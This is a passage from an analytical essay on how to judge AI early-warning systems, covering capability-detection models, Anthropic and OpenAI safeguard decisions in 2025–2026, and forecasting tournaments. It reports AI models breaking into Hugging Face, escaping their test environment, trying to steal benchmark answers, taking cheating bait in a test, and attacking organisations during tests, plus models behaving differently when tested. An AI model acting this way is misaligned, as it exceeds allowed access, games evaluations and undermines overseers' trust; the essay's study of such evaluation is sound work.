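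The speed-up in the example is realistic too. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored far above the earlier trend on an index of models' ability to break into realistic systems, included in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A margin based on the fastest past rise would have been too small for that jump, so evaluators also depend on forecasts of when capabilities will arrive.

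### A mathematical model of testing

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places all dangers on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples. Each test looks for one level of danger. If the AI system is below that level, the test always comes back negative. If the system has reached it, the test may detect this or miss it. The testers' estimate is the highest level they detect, so it can be too low but never too high.

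The quality of the tests at each level is a detection rate, *r*. When *r* is the same at every level, the chance that testers detect nothing in the top *d* points of a system's true range is:

Chance of detecting nothing = e^(−r × d)

At a rate of 0.5 per point, testers have a 37% chance of detecting nothing in the top 2 points and an 8% chance of detecting nothing in the top 5. Their estimate is too low by about 1/*r* on average, which is 2 points at this rate and half a point at a rate of 2 per point.

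Bova and colleagues look for two signs of failure. One is bias, the average gap between the estimated danger and the true danger. The other is late detection, when a system has been above the dangerous level for some time before a test reveals it. In the next table, the dangerous level is 5, and the true danger rises by one point per time step.

| Testing | Chance of never detecting that the system passed level 5 | Average delay if testers do detect it |
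|---|---|---|
| Strong tests at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak tests at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong tests up to level 6, very few above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak tests up to level 6, very few above | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

Weak tests do surprisingly well if they cover every level, because a system that keeps improving gives testers more chances to notice. The second weak set has a shorter average delay than the first only because the average leaves out the 40% of cases in which testers never notice, so an auditor who looked only at delays would prefer the worse set.

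Testing only for the most severe dangers also gives testers little evidence of a rising trend, so the company may be unprepared when a severe result arrives. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the models' current level and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate a race between companies in which spending on new tests falls early. The estimates stay accurate for a while, then fall far below the true danger just after systems pass the dangerous level. A good record on earlier models is therefore weak evidence that a company's tests will work on its next model.

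The model puts all dangers on one scale, which real dangers do not fit, and Bova and colleagues accept that detection rates are hard to infer from actual evaluations. Because the model has no false alarms, it also cannot represent the downsides of unnecessary precautions, which are what people argue about in the best-documented decisions of 2025.

### Four ways to be wrong

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. METR notes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while users have months to discover better ways of using it. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Testers deserve blame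 for leaving out a technique that was well known at the time, but hardly for missing one that users invented later.

Even a well-elicited score can be a poor guide to harm. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The results in a real laboratory were different. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people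 with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

A company can also put the threshold in the wrong place, or describe it too vaguely for readers to tell where it is. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Until April 2026, its wording could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These standards differ because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic then clarified that it meant the rate of progress. Two months earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that this conclusion required more subjective judgement than it would like.

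Finally, testers can give a correct warning that changes nothing. Bova and colleagues describe companies that dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then spend their effort on new tests to justify the dismissal. Better testing cannot fix this. If the testers explained the result clearly, an inquiry should fault the people who received it.

### The precautions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. These included filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but wrote in the accompanying report that the model had done so much better than its predecessor on key tests that the company "could not rule out the need". The version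 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed ordinary safeguards only for models sufficiently far below the dangerous level, so this doubt was enough to trigger the stricter ones.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could carry out tasks online, as having High capability in biology. According to one of its 2025 system cards (safety reports that accompany new models), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published policies, preserves this reasoning.

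The laboratory trial is the best later evidence about both decisions. It ran that summer and included Opus 4 and several OpenAI models, though not ChatGPT agent. The main result suggests the danger from novices was smaller than the companies feared. But so few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had tripled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

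Suppose a company had thought it equally likely that AI tripled the odds or had no effect. A trial with the usual 5% risk of a false positive would find no significant effect 95% of the time if AI had no effect, and 27% of the time if it tripled the odds. A non-significant result alone should therefore lower the company's estimate of the probability that AI tripled the odds from 50% to about 22%. The slightly worse result with AI should lower it somewhat further. Even at 22%, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than about a fifth of the loss it would avoid, so the trial does not show that the safeguards were a mistake.

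The companies' fears were also common among experts at the time. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not know the trial's outcome to predict it. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would succeed, about five times the actual figure. Virologists' median forecast was 40%, further off than the 16% median among people with a strong forecasting record. An inquiry that called the companies alarmist would have to call most of these experts alarmist too.

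If the safeguards were unnecessary for the 2025 models, Anthropic erred on the side of caution, and its mistake may mostly have been acting too early. By April 2026 Anthropic thought a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the threshold for help with known weapons, according to *Section 2* of an online digest of its system card. That conclusion came mostly from the company's own tests, which may overstate what novices can do in a laboratory. Still, Anthropic had spent the intervening year testing its filters on real users. METR recommends starting early because practice should help developers block fewer harmless questions.

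### The cyberattack tests of 2026

Two calls by OpenAI in 2026 are more informative, because evidence arrived within weeks. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find security flaws and build parts of an attack, but could not carry out a whole attack on well-protected targets by itself. The company therefore rated it High rather than Critical, and kept that rating in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July. On 21 July it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Sol and a more capable unreleased model used at least three previously unknown flaws.

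This does not prove the rating wrong. To reach Critical, a model must succeed against many hardened systems or devise whole new attacks on them. A stronger model had also taken part in the attack. Epoch AI argues that the details of the attack were hard to predict but the ability was not. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulated company network, a job it estimated would take human experts several working days. Epoch AI published its argument the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so hindsight could easily have biased it, but the test results it cites are from before the disclosure.

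OpenAI lacked a good test of whether the models would attack someone without being told to. Shevlane and colleagues had called for tests of such tendencies three years earlier. After the break-in, OpenAI built one. It took the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test whose answers the models had tried to steal, and added bait for a model inclined to cheat. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Sol took the bait in 56% of these tests when its usual safeguards were off. OpenAI built the test within six weeks of the disclosure, so it could probably have built something similar earlier. Like the sycophantic update to ChatGPT, this looks like a miss that a better process could have avoided. But people who design a test after an incident know what to look for, and the new test may not catch the next surprise.

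The tests were only partly at fault. OpenAI already knew from correct results that its models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but it did not change its precautions enough and ran the models in an environment they could escape. Afterwards it paused some training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers during training, so the testers built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than Sol, and used two undisclosed flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out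 of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

The August warning was therefore right by OpenAI's own later assessment. The company's recent embarrassing miss may have made it readier to announce a danger, but that would not explain Astra's results on flaws that were unknown when the test began. A stronger objection is that OpenAI was assessing its own warning. It said in August that government agencies and safety organisations would also test the model, and their results would be better evidence than OpenAI's own.

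OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger safeguards, including monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges limiting access will also prevent some businesses and agencies from using the model to fix their own security weaknesses. If criminals are getting similar tools elsewhere, a long delay for defenders could do real harm.

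### A judgement that leans the other way

Anthropic's recent decisions on biology carry more risk of a miss. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the company's higher biological threshold, which covers new weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-funded attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

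In 2025, uncertainty about the lower threshold was enough for Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic was uncertain about the higher threshold but still treated both models as below it. The practical difference may be small, because the models already had strong biological safeguards and the plan for the higher threshold mainly extends similar protection to more uses. But if either model is in fact above the threshold, those other uses have less protection than Anthropic's own plan requires.

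Anthropic had also revised the definition of the higher threshold on 26 May, shortly before the Mythos 5 decision. It wanted the definition to fit the threat more closely, and may well have succeeded. An auditor could check whether the change affected the outcome by judging Mythos 5 under both the old and new definitions.

A laboratory trial would be a better check, but METR expects trials with experts to be much harder than trials with novices. Skilled teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something. For now, the higher threshold depends largely on the kinds of evidence that led experts to overestimate how much help novices would get in 2025. The same error may not recur, because expert users can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

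### What outside grades measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

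| Part of the policy | Median score | Score with the best practice of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could copy established practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Most also scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which matter particularly for an early warning system. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

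These grades cover only companies' written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from those commitments, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company's testers may be much better or worse than its policy suggests. Anthropic received the highest grade, and its model Claude still attacked three organisations during tests in 2026, but one such failure is weak evidence against the grades.

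A company's written policies still matter when outsiders assign blame. If a company wrote that it "may consider" pausing development, nobody can later show that it broke a promise by continuing. California's law makes this worse in one respect, because it allows fines when a company violates its own policy, so a company that promises less has a lower risk of being fined.

The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to keep its risks acceptably low whatever its competitors do. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company will not follow. A strict grader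 might mark Anthropic down for this change even if the new policy describes the company's behaviour more accurately.

### Predictions that somebody can check

To measure how well a company detects dangerous abilities, auditors need predictions that it recorded before release. For each ability, the company could state the probability that users will get the model to show it within six months. It should include abilities it considers unlikely, and give the predictions to an outside body that can publish them later. Otherwise, rivals may dismiss the company's warnings as advertising.

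Suppose a company gives a 10% probability to each of 30 abilities across several models, so about 3 should appear, but users demonstrate 9. If the 10% estimates were right and the abilities were independent, 9 or more would appear only about once in 500 times, so the company is probably underestimating its models. The evidence against the company would be much weaker if all nine came from one new technique that every tester in the industry had overlooked.

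Safeguards complicate the comparison because ordinary users cannot reveal an ability that the company has blocked. The company should therefore make separate predictions for the public version and for vetted testers with fuller access. OpenAI already plans to give some defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and the defenders' results could show how accurate OpenAI's original tests were.

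An AI system's biological abilities need to be tested in controlled trials, since nobody should wait for users to demonstrate them. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict anything useful. It says finding people who can run the trials well is a bigger obstacle than money. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, while two leading sets of biology test questions cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

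The proposal assumes that a company can strengthen the safeguards on a released model if a later trial finds a danger. A company cannot do this once it has let anyone download the model, so the trial would have to happen before that kind of release.

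## Judging forecasting bodies

Almost all the work of forecasting bodies is publishing probabilities that outsiders can check later, which few AI companies do. Forecasting bodies should therefore be the easiest warning systems to judge, but most of their questions about AI have no answer yet, and whether a forecast counts as right can depend on how the question was worded.

### The 2022 tournament

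In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 people about the dangers of AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and the others were "superforecasters", who had been among the most accurate people in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

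By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four AI results that both groups had thought less likely than not, with the probability each group gave them.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
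| Their score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four questions all depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who underestimated that was likely to get all four wrong. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right and the questions independent, all four results would have occurred together about once in 32,000 times. With the same probabilities but a single cause settling all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely result, which would still make the forecasts a bad miss but a far less surprising one.

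The same problem affects any comparison of the two groups. The experts' probability for each result was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives evidence of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but if the four questions amount to one test, the evidence is less than 4 to 1.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.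 They may simply have been optimistic about their own subjects. Someone who looked only at the AI results would fall into the forecaster's dilemma and credit the experts with too much insight.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions.

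Combining forecasts helped more. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. For example, suppose two forecasters say 10% and 50%, and we combine them by averaging to get 30%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while the combined forecast scores 0.49. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.13 and the combined forecast scores 0.09. The combined forecast is better by 0.04 either way. A median usually helps too, but is not guaranteed to. Combining cannot remove an error that everyone shares, so it helped little when nearly everyone underestimated AI. Even the combined forecasts did not beat the rule that continues the trend.

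Governments would most like to know whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe, and the tournament did not help them decide. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. This is a weak test, since 38 questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly. More questions close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

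### A year of faster forecasts

Another group did better at predicting AI over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people what would happen by the end of that year, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. The forecasters were not a neutral sample, since most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

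| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
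| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. It was least accurate on Cybench, which is the most useful of the five for warning because it tests skills that an attacker needs. Epoch AI read some forecasters' explanations and suspects the forecast missed because some forecasters had not extended the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

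The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, but extending the past trend would also have missed. Many forecasters seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and the survey had given them an old starting figure. Tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. An auditor should blame the survey's designers for the old figure and the forecasters for only a little of the remaining error.

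The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help a novice make such weapons. That may be too harsh, because people who said 30% may have been roughly right about the danger even if they misjudged OpenAI's decision. OpenAI first raised the biological rating as a precaution, and the later laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI.

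This group correctly expected fast progress, but that does not seem to be why it did well. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. As in the tournament, short-term accuracy did not show who was right about the long term.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts for new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts come from universities, companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

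In August and September 2025, the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one. According to the panel's report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve one, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2040.

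The first solution came within a year. On 8 September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that mathematicians at OpenAI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that computers can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the day after the announcement that several checking programs accepted every step.

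The next table scores the panel's median expert and Dan Mayland as if the question had resolved "yes". Mayland is a professional superforecaster who helped write the panel's report and explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

| Deadline | Median expert | Brier score | Mayland | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
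| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 2% | 0.96 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |

The median expert does worse than someone who always says 50% on the first two deadlines, but better on the third. A critic could quote the 20% and a defender the 60%, although both numbers reflect the same opinion about the same event. An auditor should report all three forecasts and count them as one test.

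The score of 0.64 is evidence that the panel expects too little of AI, though even a well-calibrated panel should see one in five of its 20% forecasts come true. The evidence would be stronger if an observer had chosen this forecast before knowing the answer. Instead, people singled it out from the panel's many forecasts because the proofs were sensational.

The early date adds to the evidence. If the experts had spread their 10% evenly over the months to the end of 2027, they would have given only about a 4% or 5% chance to a solution in the first year.

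The two proofs were also part of a wider change, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, describes as a "new era of mathematics" that arrived suddenly as AI became much more powerful. So the panel's experts probably underestimated how good AI would become at mathematical research, rather than just being unlucky about one unexpectedly easy problem. But the second proof does not count as another miss, because the panel asked only whether AI would solve at least one of the problems, and the same improvement in AI probably led to both proofs. The earlier trend of one solved problem in about 25 years would also have been a poor guide.

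Other forecasters were hardly quicker than the panel. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (Metaculus, 2024), a question on a public forecasting platform, 17 people gave a 26.5% chance that an AI working independently would solve one before 2030 and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), on the same platform, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38% in late 2025. These questions differ from the panel's, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the panel's error was common and is therefore weak evidence that this panel is worse than its rivals.

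The experts' written reasons reveal more than the score. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. He was nearly right about the timing, though OpenAI got there first. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought in June 2025 that mathematicians were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Many who gave low probabilities argued that language models could not produce the deep new ideas required, and several forecasters thought AI would need an entirely new design. Others gave low probabilities because the prize's rules are slow. An expert who said 20% because they doubted AI's abilities was wrong about AI, but gets the same score as one who said 20% because of the rules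 and may have understood AI well.

### What exactly was the question?

The question may not have resolved yet. Under the panel's rules, it resolves "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution found by AI or by people who say that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.

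Mayland took the first rule to mean formal recognition by the Clay Institute, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On that reading, a solution from September 2026 cannot count before September 2028. He therefore put the chance for 2027 at 2%. If the answer is "no", he will score an almost perfect 0.0004, even though AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline.

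The Clay Mathematics Institute has been careful so far. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called that problem "apparently" settled. Its December update welcomed the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and defended the "unhurried nature" of the institute's evaluations. The Forecasting Research Institute must decide whether such statements are credible reports of a solution. Under the strict reading, even the 2030 deadline may come too early, because the Clay Institute took more than seven years to recognise the only earlier solution.

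Mayland did nothing wrong by reading the rules closely. But "2% by 2027" reflected a prize committee's timetable, and a government official might have mistaken it for a forecast about AI. The panel could have avoided this by asking separately when experts would accept a proof and when the Clay Institute would recognise it.

The panel had to correct its report because of a different wording problem. Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-winning novels and does years of research in days, weeks or months. In the first edition of the report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave the rapid version a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. But the survey had asked experts to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each description in 2030.

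The share of panelists a forecaster expects to call progress rapid can differ greatly from the chance the forecaster gives to unmistakably rapid progress. One forecaster may feel sure that progress will be mixed and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid. Another may see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that none does. Both could answer 23%, but only the second sees a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress.

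Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* had already reported that the experts gave rapid progress "only a 23% chance" by the time critics had explained the problem. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, thanks the institute for revising both the announcement and the report. The institute deserves credit for publishing the full wording of its questions, because nobody could have found the mistake without it. The mistake was still avoidable, since anyone comparing the headline with the question could have seen that they did not match.

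Wording matters even more for very small probabilities, the kind people often want from a warning about catastrophe. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and had examples of rare events to guide them. A body that publishes such an estimate should first test more than one wording.

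### How quickly forecasters change their minds

A forecasting body that misses one jump in AI can still be useful if it reacts quickly. The panel has had several chances to do so.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, gives the median expert forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. As a reader pointed out, the section had just 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast and the result differed by only about three correct answers.

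The next example is harder to explain by a small test. METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts' forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months, but it had doubled in under three weeks. Anthropic had already described Mythos in April, so panelists who followed the news had some reason to expect a jump.

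The same survey repeated a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, using a scale on which electricity is level 8 and the Industrial Revolution is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

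An auditor can examine how forecasters revise a forecast for 2050 long before anyone can score it. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, their future revisions should average about zero, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. A long series of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that they are reacting too slowly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year, to 2047.

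This is a reason for suspicion, though the methods may all have responded to the same few surprises. The panel may be right to change its forecasts of AI's effect on society only slightly, because that effect depends on laws, prices and habits as well as on what AI can do. A small change is harder to justify on questions about AI and research, because the panel answered the 2026 survey before the proofs of that autumn. If its next forecasts about AI in science hardly move, its members should be able to explain why.

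### Published answers and useful questions

Sarma and colleagues think the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge any forecaster's calibration. The Forecasting Research Institute has done more than most to change this by publishing results that reflect badly on its own participants. Other bodies could easily look better by leaving questions out. Suppose a body's average Brier score on 50 questions is 0.20, and on its five worst questions it gave a 10% probability to events that happened. If it drops those five without saying so, its average improves to 0.13.

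Sometimes a body has a good reason to drop a question. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of rated risks in April 2025, so the AI Digest survey could not resolve its question about that rating. The expert panel excluded a question about AI tutoring from its analysis because many people had misunderstood it. A body should list every question it has asked, including the abandoned ones, explain each decision, and let outsiders resolve the doubtful cases. The panel's question about AGI is weak here because the panelists will vote on the answer themselves.

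The list should include what a simple rule, such as assuming the current trend will continue, would have predicted for each question. A forecasting body that cannot beat that rule over many ordinary questions adds little. The trend is a good guide in quiet periods but a poor one when something new happens, which is when people most need a warning. An auditor could therefore name in advance the questions on which a sudden change would do the most harm, and compare the body's forecasts with the trend on those questions separately, whether or not the change comes.

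Even perfect forecasts may be of little use to someone who has to make a decision. A hospital manager, for example, can do nothing with the probability of a Millennium Prize. The panel has since turned to more practical matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel's previous survey asked about global catastrophes, rising authoritarianism and cybercrime.

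Sarma and colleagues argue that officials underuse forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a probability alone whether anything they do would change it, and recommend asking what would happen under different policies. Suppose forecasters give an 8% chance of a cyberattack that would cost a country's hospitals $200 million next year. The health minister cannot tell from that whether the government should pay for faster software repairs. If the forecasters add that the chance would fall to 3% with the repairs, the minister can work out that the repairs would reduce the expected loss by $10 million and are worth buying if they cost less than that.

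## Why accurate warnings are often ignored

Disbelief is only one of the ways an accurate warning can fail, and some of the others are the warner's fault. A health minister may receive a clear forecast of cyberattacks on hospitals, with an estimate of the benefit of faster repairs, and still do nothing. People call the failure to believe or act on accurate warnings the Cassandra problem, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth to whom Apollo gave the power to see the future, then cursed so that nobody would believe her. The name implies that the listener is at fault, much as Betts did when he wrote that leaders often dismiss correct estimates.

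### Where warnings stop

A warning achieves nothing unless somebody receives, understands and believes it, ranks it above other demands, and acts on it. Brante, De Franco and colleagues (2011), in *‘Worse, Not Better?’*, describe much the same sequence in the European Union's efforts to prevent wars. They think investigators look for signs that harm was coming but seldom check whether anyone turned those signs into a warning or whether the recipient recognised it as one.

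Many warnings never reach the right person because large organisations pass information up through several layers of staff, any of whom can delay or omit it. The FBI's first call to the Democratic National Committee got no further than a help desk. People can bypass these layers to give a warning, but at some risk to themselves. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) describes how Captain Brett Crozier lost command of the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt in 2020 after copying too many people into an outspoken warning about the coronavirus on board.

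A recipient may also lack the training to understand the evidence. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with formulas and charts showing that Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. In a talk for Big Think, the former White House security official Richard Clarke said that Markopolos was talking to lawyers, and "they didn't get it". Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who invests for a living, points out that the regulators did not need the mathematics, because they could have asked the many finance experts who already distrusted Madoff for simpler ways to catch him.

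People who understand a warning may still reject it because of who makes it or whose politics it seems to favour. In 1975 reporters and diplomats predicted that the Khmer Rouge, the communist rebels about to take over Cambodia, would carry out mass killings. According to the encyclopedia article *Early Warning*, people on the political left in other countries refused to believe them. More than a million Cambodians died under the regime.

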